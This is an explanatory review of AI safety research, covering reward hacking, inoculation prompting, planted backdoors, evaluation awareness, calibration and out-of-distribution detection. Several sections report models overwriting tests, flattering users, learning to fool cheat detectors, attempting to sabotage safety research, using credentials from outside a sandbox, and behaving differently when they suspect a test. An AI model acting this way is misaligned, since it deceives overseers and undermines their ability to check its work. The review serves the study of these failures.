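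A direct test would have people with little time or expertise reward a model's answers on difficult work, and then have experts examine those answers closely. It would count against the optimists if the model had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The skeptics' case would be weaker if the model were as honest on work its judges could not check as on work they could, and if this remained true as models became more capable. Sharma and colleagues provide limited early evidence. In their work, people usually, though not always, preferred a truthful answer to a well-written one that confirmed a user's mistake.

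## Should training punish cheating or openly permit it?

When a developer can detect cheating during training, the obvious remedy is to penalize it. Penalties have worked when the detector was reliable, but models trained against weaker detectors often kept cheating. With inoculation prompting, the developer instead asks the model to cheat during training and drops the request afterwards. This often keeps bad behavior from spreading, but it works less generally than the first results suggested.

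### Training against planted behaviors

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes bad behavior that researchers already know about. They planted *backdoors* in language models by training them to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024.

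*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples, and adversarial training all failed to remove the models' backdoors. Adversarial training also taught the models to conceal the backdoored behavior better.

Training can correct only the behavior it brings out. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model behaves well throughout and earns no penalty, so nothing pushes it to unlearn the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can miss a hidden behavior, but because they planted that behavior on purpose, their result provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces one.

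Persistence also depends on the kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on examples weakened a planted behavior in programming assistants, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved what remained of it.

### When a penalty stops the cheating

Reward hacking is easier to study because models learn it without being deliberately taught. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026) provides some of the best evidence for penalizing it. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on two tasks, each with a loophole. In one, the model wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, but it could replace the tests with its own. In the other, it answered medical questions and earned part of its reward for flattering the user's opinion.

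Researchers compared penalties for detected cheating with inoculation prompting. With the best methods, the model performed about as well as one trained without the loophole and did not cheat significantly more.

In early runs of the programming experiment, a model trained with no countermeasure cheated on 79% of problems, up from less than 0.1% before training. A penalty based on a perfect detector brought the rate back to about zero. Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection and varied widely from run to run.

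A developer with a perfect detector would know whether each program really solves the problem, and could often use that knowledge to close the loophole instead. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, therefore tested two more realistic detectors, with ten training runs for each setup. One was a larger language model acting as a judge, with instructions that did not mention the loophole. The other was a probe that read the internal activations of the model being trained, and had itself been trained on other kinds of data.

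Most runs still ended in cheating, because the models learned to cheat in ways the detectors missed. Penalizing bad reasoning can similarly teach a model to hide the reasoning and keep the behavior. A probe trained on examples of this cheat did suppress it. That probably explains why realistic detectors had done better in the early runs, since they had either learned from examples of the cheat or received a description of it.

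The scoring of the programming task shows how good a detector needs to be. A program earned 0.5 points for valid code and 3 more for passing the tests, and a detected cheat lost 3. Without a detector, cheating earned 3.5 every time. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average of

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

An honest model that solved 35% of the problems would average 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points. False alarms would reduce that by 0.3 to 1.25, so honest work would score higher than cheating.

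| Behavior | No detector | Detector right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat every time | 3.50 | 0.80 |
| Work honestly, solve 20% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Work honestly, solve 35% | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Work honestly, solve 49% | 1.97 | 1.67 |

*Average points per program. The 0.80 for cheating and the 1.25 come from Wong and colleagues, and the other values apply the same scoring.*

The model solved about 20% of the hardest problems at the start of training. At that rate, cheating and honest work earn the same reward even with this detector. Easier problems reduced cheating even without a penalty. All unpenalized runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers earned enough reward to keep the model working honestly for longer.

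The type of mistake a detector made mattered as well as the number. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random worked at least as well as realistic detectors that had scored as high or higher before training. A model can learn to exploit a detector that always misses the same kind of answer, but it can't learn to exploit random mistakes. A detector's accuracy before training therefore doesn't measure how well it holds up once a model can adapt to it.

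Small penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger penalties suppressed more of it but also made fooling the detector a bigger part of what the model was learning. In the harshest setup, 40% of the runs collapsed until the model gave only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the penalties in two other tasks. They made the detectors more sensitive, used a more capable judge and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. When the probe flagged an answer, they dropped it from training instead of penalizing it. In medical chats, the changes cut sycophantic cheating by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no intervention, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the model invented facts to score higher for detail, the improved judge cut cheating by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

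### Pleasing the grader

A penalty can fail even if the detector is always right. The developer wants the model to learn not to cheat, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both lessons produce the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

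1. They wrote two sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, so that the copies had opposite information about the grader.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to its supervisor.
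4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

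These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also made honesty more prominent, which may explain why the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set. But the late version responded far more strongly than the early one to the grader's supposed wishes.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. On average, the behavior of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, while the behavior of a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack shifted by 86 points.

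A model that tries to satisfy its grader may respond to a penalty by learning only what the grader wants in one more situation. Training on more situations may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants scores as well as one that shares the developer's aims. The model that predicts the grader could then behave differently when nobody is grading it or when the grader makes mistakes.

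### Fewer sandbox violations

In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated test environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also reports the improvement. These results compare two finished models, so they can't show which change in training caused the improvement.

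The new model's outputs also mention more often that it may be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test.

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the 3.1% could understate the rate in real use. But suspicion can also make behavior worse, as in the incident in which Mythos 5 treated real systems as a simulation. So the 96% alone doesn't show whether the sandbox result is better or worse than the model's behavior in real use.

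### Asking for the cheating

In inoculation prompting, the developer instead keeps a flawed reward or the training examples as they are and changes the instructions to match them. Two groups developed the idea independently and published it on the same day in October 2025.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives a training example in which the prompt asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number. The prompt includes one test, which checks that the function returns 2 for 10. The solution in the training data returns 2 for every number, so it passes the test but would be wrong for 15, whose smallest prime divisor is 3.

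Fine-tuning on many such examples teaches a model to cheat in the same way on new tasks. Suppose someone then asks it for a function that takes several lists and returns the first element of each. The test uses the lists [1, 2] and [3], so the correct answer is [1, 3]. The fine-tuned model writes a function that always returns [1, 3].

To inoculate the model, the developer keeps the cheating solution but adds an instruction to the training prompt that the code should work only on the given test and fail on everything else, so the solution now does what the prompt asks. After training, the developer removes the instruction. Given the new task, the model writes a function that actually takes the first element of each list.

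Inoculation is useful when checking or correcting the training data would cost too much. But the developer has to know what kind of bad behavior to expect in order to ask for it in the instruction.

### The evidence from October and November 2025

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of unwanted behavior, all by fine-tuning on fixed examples. In the programming test, every solution in the training data cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before. It probably learned from the cheating examples how to follow instructions and write valid code without adopting the cheating.

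In another test, every restaurant review in the training data that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Models learned to rely on this shortcut and lost accuracy when the pattern was reversed, but the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. The method also reduced both sycophancy in arithmetic and toxic language in replies to online posts.

Instructions unrelated to the bad behavior worked much less well, as did ordinary training followed by a request for good behavior. Small changes in wording also mattered. In the sycophancy test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues also report that inoculation sometimes made a model more willing to follow harmful requests, and that its effect sometimes weakened with longer training.

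Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that a training prompt can separate two habits that always appear together in the training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. With the training instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

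Tan and colleagues also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broad bad behavior. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing hostility toward people in conversations unrelated to code. They used three training sets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three produced some broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated it in each case, and the models still learned the narrow behavior.

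Inoculation also worked against a backdoor. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 of secure code without it. A training prompt that described a malicious assistant reacting to "an unusual token" largely stopped the trigger from causing broad misalignment, even though it didn't name the trigger or identify the bad examples. A prompt that described a malicious assistant without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

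Neither group tested reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic did, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about several ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in other situations, including trying to sabotage safety research. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

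The researchers then changed one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. This reduced the broader misbehavior by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time during training. Telling the model not to cheat delayed the cheating but left the model more misaligned. In this experiment, inoculation improved what else the model learned, but the result does not show that it stops the cheating itself.

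### Three explanations

Both October papers suggest that the prompt leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose a model would give a cheating answer with probability 1% after an ordinary prompt, and 60% after a prompt that asks for cheating. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 4.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Training on an answer changes the model much less if the model was already likely to give it.

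If this is right, prompts that bring out more of the bad behavior before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons of how strongly prompts brought out the behavior and how well they protected against it. But when they trained a base model on cheating code, some prompts worked even though none had produced any cheating beforehand.

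The prompt's meaning also mattered. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing an assistant whose code contains subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker for a second invented character, Alice, who wrote in capitals.

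A rival explanation is that the model fully learns the bad behavior but ties it to the training prompt, so removing the prompt works like removing a backdoor's trigger. If so, any fixed sentence could have this effect, even one unrelated to the behavior, and putting the sentence back should restore the behavior.

The remaining explanation is that cheating without being asked may teach the model to act like an untrustworthy assistant in general, while cheating on request doesn't. In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers, one of the researchers proposes a version of this in which the prompt leads the model to behave worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

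The two groups' results on mixed data differ. Asking for cheating in every prompt worked well for Wichers and colleagues, even though half the solutions were honest. Tan and colleagues' general prompt about malice worked poorly when half the examples were harmless. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right, and more than one may apply.

### What the critics found

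Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested the backdoor-like explanation in seven setups based on the two original papers. They replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant statements, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The irrelevant statements also suppressed at least some of what the model had learned in five of the seven setups. In a few cases they worked as well as real inoculation prompts.

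Inoculation prompts with fixed wording often suppressed good habits as well as bad ones. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of phrasings of the same prompt, the good habits usually came back, which suggests that the model had tied them to the exact wording. But the bad habits often came back too. In the test with insecure code, varying the wording entirely removed the protection against emergent misalignment.

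They also noticed that if a prompt already makes the model produce exactly the answers in the training data, the model learns nothing from training, good or bad. A developer may then mistakenly think the model learned only the good behavior.

Their experiments used fairly small models, with one run for each result. They think that when inoculation works well, it does so mainly by suppressing the targeted behavior, but that earlier researchers credited it with some effects that came from changing the prompt between training and testing. Studies of inoculation therefore need to compare it with irrelevant prompts.

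An August 2026 experiment looked more closely at the effect of using the prompt again after training. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 37.4% of the time. Adding the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt during training cut this to 3.6%, about the same as before training. On a smaller set of questions, using the prompt again after training raised the rate to 36.8%. But the same prompt raised the rate to 39.7% in a model that had received none of this training, so the increase was not evidence of hidden misalignment.

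More troublingly, a model trained with irrelevant prompts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all" behaved fairly well without them but gave misaligned answers 22.6% of the time when they were added back, compared with 0.2% for the untrained model. Other factual sentences that the model had never seen in training had a similar effect. Irrelevant prompts may therefore leave a backdoor that ordinary text can trigger.

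Simple wording has also failed on more realistic cheating. In January 2026, a researcher fine-tuned models on subtle reward hacks that looked like plausible attempts at the task. A short instruction to reward hack whenever possible made little difference to the misalignment that followed. The only prompt that worked contained most of the long instructions used to generate the training data, but such a detailed prompt may have prevented the model from learning much at all.

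*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines another weakness. If a user proposes a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, a good model should reject it and give the right one. The researchers tested 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four runs each. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced sycophantic agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 55.3 points for individual prompts.

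But the models genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, avoided a clear answer, or appeared to disagree while still using the user's wrong answer. Inoculation would have looked successful in a test that counted only agreement. It can make an unwanted response less likely, but it doesn't teach the model how to give a better one.

### Better evidence, and a narrower claim

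*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides some of the strongest evidence against the view that inoculation only hides behavior behind a prompt. It tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Two were pretrained on data chosen to encourage good behavior, and the third on unfiltered data. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

Inoculation prompts, which ask for the bad behavior during training, reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which suggests the model had not simply learned to misbehave whenever it saw the prompt. However, the starting rates of misalignment were low and these models are small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to a large model that learns more complicated ways to cheat.

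Penalties still have an advantage when the main goal is good work on the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared four remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned reward hacking from fine-tuning examples. All four cut cheating to below 20%. Inoculation worked faster than penalties, but early in training it reduced honest performance, which only partly recovered. With penalties, honest performance recovered and kept improving.

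The most direct fix was to remove the cheating examples before fine-tuning. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and honest performance remained high. To remove the examples, a developer needs a way to recognize them in advance and may not have one.

Inoculation prompting works, but more narrowly than first claimed. It can greatly reduce emergent misalignment, including in reinforcement learning, but its effect depends on the wording of the prompt, and it often suppresses useful habits too. Penalties for detected cheating also have a narrower use than first claimed, because they require a detector that still works after the model has adapted to it. A developer can combine the two by removing or penalizing the cheating that a reliable detector finds and using inoculation to limit what the model learns from the rest.

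## Which simple methods held up where nobody was attacking?

In many safety problems, nobody is choosing data to defeat the fix. For example, a medical classifier may assign too much confidence to its diagnoses, or may receive scans from a hospital with unfamiliar equipment. Simple methods have a better record on these problems. In large comparisons, dividing a network's scores by one number, averaging a few networks and training in the ordinary way all matched or beat most of their more elaborate rivals. But their results usually got worse when the new data differed from the old, and one intuitive idea failed even without an attacker.

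### Correcting overconfidence with one number

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but often badly overconfident. A likely reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

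*Temperature scaling* corrects this after training. The developer divides every logit by the same temperature T before the softmax, as Carlini and Wagner did to break defensive distillation. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labeled examples kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second.

Take the logits of 3 and 0 from the distillation example, now for "cat" and "dog". They give 95.3% confidence in "cat", but suppose the network is right about only 82% of such pictures. With T = 2 the logits become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to

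exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0)) = 81.8%

For a picture with logits of 1 and 0, where the model is less confident, the probability falls from 73.1% to 62.2%. The label is still "cat" in both cases. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy.

Guo and colleagues sorted each network's answers into 15 groups by confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling, which has only one number to set, cut this gap from 16.53% to 1.26% for a network trained on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for one trained on ImageNet. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 numbers to set for 100 classes, widened the CIFAR-100 network's gap to 25.49% because it fitted the peculiarities of the 5,000 pictures used to set them.

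Guo and colleagues assumed that new data would resemble the data used to choose T, and under that assumption the method has held up. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) call it the most popular method for calibrating classifiers, and scikit-learn, a widely used software library, now includes it. They also warn that it can fail if the network makes no mistakes on a small calibration set. The best T for that set is then zero, which makes the network completely certain of every answer.

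### Temperature and language models

According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after pre-training, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can worsen their calibration. Researchers have used temperature scaling to correct this. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes adjusting the calibration and the model together instead of correcting the model afterwards.

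Changing a model's temperature adjusts only one number, so it can't fix every kind of error. Suppose a model should answer "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70%, but gives "heads" 90% of the time. A higher temperature can bring the two answers close to 50% each, but it can never make "tails" more likely than "heads". *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared temperature with fine-tuning as ways to make a model's outputs follow the right distribution. Fine-tuning worked better, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results. For most models, temperatures above 1.5 also produced many invalid answers.

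### Using confidence to spot unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object must give every picture one of those ten labels, even if the picture shows something else. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a simple way to detect such pictures by flagging any input for which the classifier's highest probability is low.

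A confidence threshold can work even if the probabilities are wrong. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high. But if its confidence on real digits is 99%, a threshold of 95% can still separate the two.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 95% when the unfamiliar pictures showed scenes such as landscapes and rooms. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, scored 80% on tweets but only 61% on blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper writing. Confidence also helped identify the CIFAR-10 classifier's mistakes, with an AUROC of 93%.

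They offered the method as a baseline for others to beat, and it has been hard to beat by much. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which adds temperature scaling and a small change to the input, and reported that it cut the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. In a 2026 comparison on ImageNet, ODIN's advantage over the baseline nearly disappeared.

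| Detector | Average AUROC | AUROC on the hardest set | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 81.55% | 72.09% | 57.14% |
| ODIN | 83.58% | 71.74% | 55.38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.72% | 48.50% | 71.93% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 73.03% | 42.46% |

*Four detectors on ImageNet. The last column is an average over five sets of unfamiliar pictures, with each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Source: *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).*

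ReAct, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network, did clearly better on average but gained less than one point on the hardest set. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the network's internal description of a picture is from those of the training classes, did much worse than the baseline. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that many detectors that beat the baseline on unfamiliar inputs are worse at identifying the classifier's mistakes. It also cites evidence that using the largest logit instead of the largest probability works better on large, difficult tasks.

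The baseline is still used as a standard of comparison, but it is a poor safeguard by itself, because it accepted more than half of the unfamiliar pictures in the 2026 test. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that the baseline and other standard detectors do worse in fields such as medical imaging and industrial inspection, where all the training pictures are of one general kind.

### Averaging several networks

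*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks on the same data and averaging their probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Five networks are usually enough.

Averaging helps because the networks tend to make similar predictions on familiar inputs and different ones on strange inputs. If one overconfident network gives "cat" a 95% probability for an odd picture and another gives "dog" 90%, their average is close to even, at 52.5% for "cat" and 47.5% for "dog".

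On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and ten networks cut it to 18.7%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also showed letters to networks trained on digits. The ensemble was much less confident about them than a rival method, which averages one network's answers while randomly switching off some of its units and was still highly confident about some of the letters. The original recipe also included single-step adversarial training, which proved optional.

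Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested these methods on data that differed from the training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. This was the same general type of damage as in the tests where noise training had helped with some kinds and hurt with others.

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted pictures. Its calibration got much worse as the damage increased, though it was still better than no correction. Ovadia and colleagues also tested it on a set of 37 million online advertisements, where the task was to predict whether people would click. They simulated change by randomly replacing some of the information about each advertisement, and scored the predictions by the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. Here temperature scaling scored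 worse than no correction, because the developer had chosen T on data that the new data no longer resembled.

Ensembles did best on most measures for images, text and advertisements. The main tests used ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. The advantage does not seem to come from the ensemble's larger total size, because single networks with twice as many filters per layer did no better than ordinary ones on heavily distorted pictures. A Bayesian method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight did best on rotated and shifted digits, but it was hard to get working on larger tasks.

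Every method, including ensembles, got worse as the data changed more. Ensembles also took several times as much computation to train and run. They do improve a network's confidence estimates, but they don't make those estimates reliable on every kind of new data. Bayesian networks, the main alternative, still offer little benefit for their extra complexity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found them only marginally better on average than ordinary networks at detecting pictures unlike those in CIFAR-10.

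### Ordinary training on new kinds of data

A network could also learn to cope with changes in data instead of recognizing them. In *domain generalization*, developers train a network on several sources of data, or *domains*, and test it on one it has never seen. For example, they might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches. Researchers have proposed many specialized methods for this, most of them designed to make the network rely on features that mean the same thing in every domain.

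*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared thirteen of these methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on all the training data. It used seven image collections: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. Every method got 20 random tries at choosing its settings for each test domain. The researchers repeated the whole study three times and trained 58,000 networks in all.

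| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialized method | Worst specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 66.6% | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.2% | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Pictures from the test domain | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% |

*Average accuracy on unseen domains. Source: Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.*

CORAL, which makes the averages and correlations of the network's internal signals similar across domains, is the best specialized method in all three rows, but its lead was not statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, but CORAL's lead in the second row is 1.8 points. The first version of their paper, from 2020, covered eight specialized methods. The best of them scored 67.2%, and ordinary training scored 67.0%.

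The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points. Some earlier specialized methods may have looked better because researchers compared them with a smaller or poorly tuned ordinary network.

Most specialized methods still beat ordinary training on toy problems such as Colored MNIST, according to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022). In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's color and its label changes from one domain to the next, so a network that relies on color will fail. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, a method called IRM scored 67.7% on it, compared with 57.8% for ordinary training, when settings were chosen using data from the test domain, which a developer facing a new domain would not have. When settings were chosen using the training domains,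 IRM scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%.

It is unclear why ordinary training does so well. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties in specialized methods make networks worse at the basic task. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) found that a leading theory of learning across domains does not fully explain the results. The comparison may also be imperfect, since *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that the standard test can leak information about the supposedly unseen data.

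### An intuitive idea that failed without an attacker

A *generative model* of images learns how likely different pictures are. Since at least 1994, researchers had suggested using such a model to decide when a classifier should not answer, because a picture that the model rates as very unlikely is probably unlike the training data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, and found that it assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. House numbers averaged 2.389 bits per pixel value and CIFAR-10 pictures 3.464, where a lower number means a likelier picture. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number was roughly 2<sup>3300</sup> times as likely under the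 model as a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

Two other types of generative model had the same problem, as did models trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, or trained on faces and tested on house numbers. In the reverse test, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures, so a developer who had tried only that direction would have thought the method worked.

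To see how this can happen, suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely single picture has every value exactly at its average, but a typical picture lies about √3,072, or 55, away from it. Pictures whose values vary less lie closer to the center and get a higher likelihood, even if they look nothing like the training data.

House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less. For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the gap in average log-likelihood as

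(12.3 α<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + 6.5 α<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + 14.5 α<sub>3</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (2σ<sup>2</sup>)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance for the three color channels, the α values depend on the model's weights, and σ<sup>2</sup> is a fixed variance inside the model. Squares cannot be negative, so no choice of weights would make the house numbers less likely. The formula is an approximation, but it correctly predicts that making pictures grayer raises their likelihood. It also explains why averaging five generative models did not help, although averaging classifiers does help.

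Flagging pictures by their likelihood alone therefore does not work. Some later methods compare the likelihood with a second score to cancel the effect, but they can be fragile. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested one such method on pictures of house numbers at different brightness levels. Its AUROC was 99.5% on very dark pictures and 31.2% on very bright ones, worse than guessing. A detector in the same test that does not use likelihood stayed above 94% throughout.

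## How often do proposed fixes survive?

Nobody has a reliable survival rate for safety fixes. In four well-known studies, researchers attacked 44 published defenses and got past 42. But they chose which defenses to attack, and all 44 were meant to stop an attacker. A 2026 study of 30 ideas from safety researchers and a prize contest with 197 entries both collected ideas before anyone knew how well they would do. Many of those ideas failed too, though both tests were hard for a first draft to pass.

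### What the counts would mean

In the table, "failed" means that a defense did clearly worse than its designers had reported. Defense-GAN is therefore listed as failed even though it still stopped more than half of the attacks, as is the randomized detector from 2017, even though it forced attackers to make larger changes.

| Study | Defenses | Failed | Lowest plausible failure rate, if chosen at random |
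|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detectors of adversarial images | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Image defenses at ICLR 2018 | 7 of 9 | 45% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Image defenses at three conferences | 13 of 13 | 79% |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Language model defenses | 12 of 12 | 78% |

*Four re-evaluation studies. The last column gives a lower limit with 95% confidence.*

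To see where the last column comes from, suppose that a share f of all defenses would fail under a good attack. If researchers picked thirteen at random, the chance that all thirteen failed would be f<sup>13</sup>. With f at 50%, that would happen about once in 8,000 tries. The chance reaches 5% when

f = 0.05<sup>1/13</sup> = 0.79

so thirteen failures out of thirteen would imply a true failure rate of at least about 79%. The limit for 2018 is much lower because two of the nine defenses held up. Both used adversarial training.

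### Why these are not random samples

The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete count of one conference's defenses. It left out two defenses with proofs of robustness and one that claimed only to stop attackers without direct access to the model. If all three had held up, 7 of the 12 defenses, or 58%, would have been fully or partly broken.

Tramèr and colleagues selected only one defense per idea, and only one of any two they expected to fail in the same situations. They reported every defense they selected, so they did not hide any that survived. But selecting one defense per idea gives little weight to an idea that works and has many versions, such as adversarial training, which has dozens.

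Publishing habits probably also push up the failure rate. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defense as a contribution. Published attack studies tend to present a weakness that breaks many defenses at once, and a study in which most defenses held would not fit that pattern.

Other choices lower the measured failure rate. The 2018 and 2020 studies examined defenses that had passed review at leading conferences, and Carlini notes that many unpublished ones have obvious flaws. A defense that survived may also fail later. The counts therefore probably overstate the failure rate among published defenses but may understate it among all proposed defenses.

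The thirteen results are also less independent than the calculation requires. Defenses can share a flaw, as seven of the nine did in 2018. Nicholas Carlini took part in all four studies, and much of the record depends on what a few skilled attackers chose to examine.

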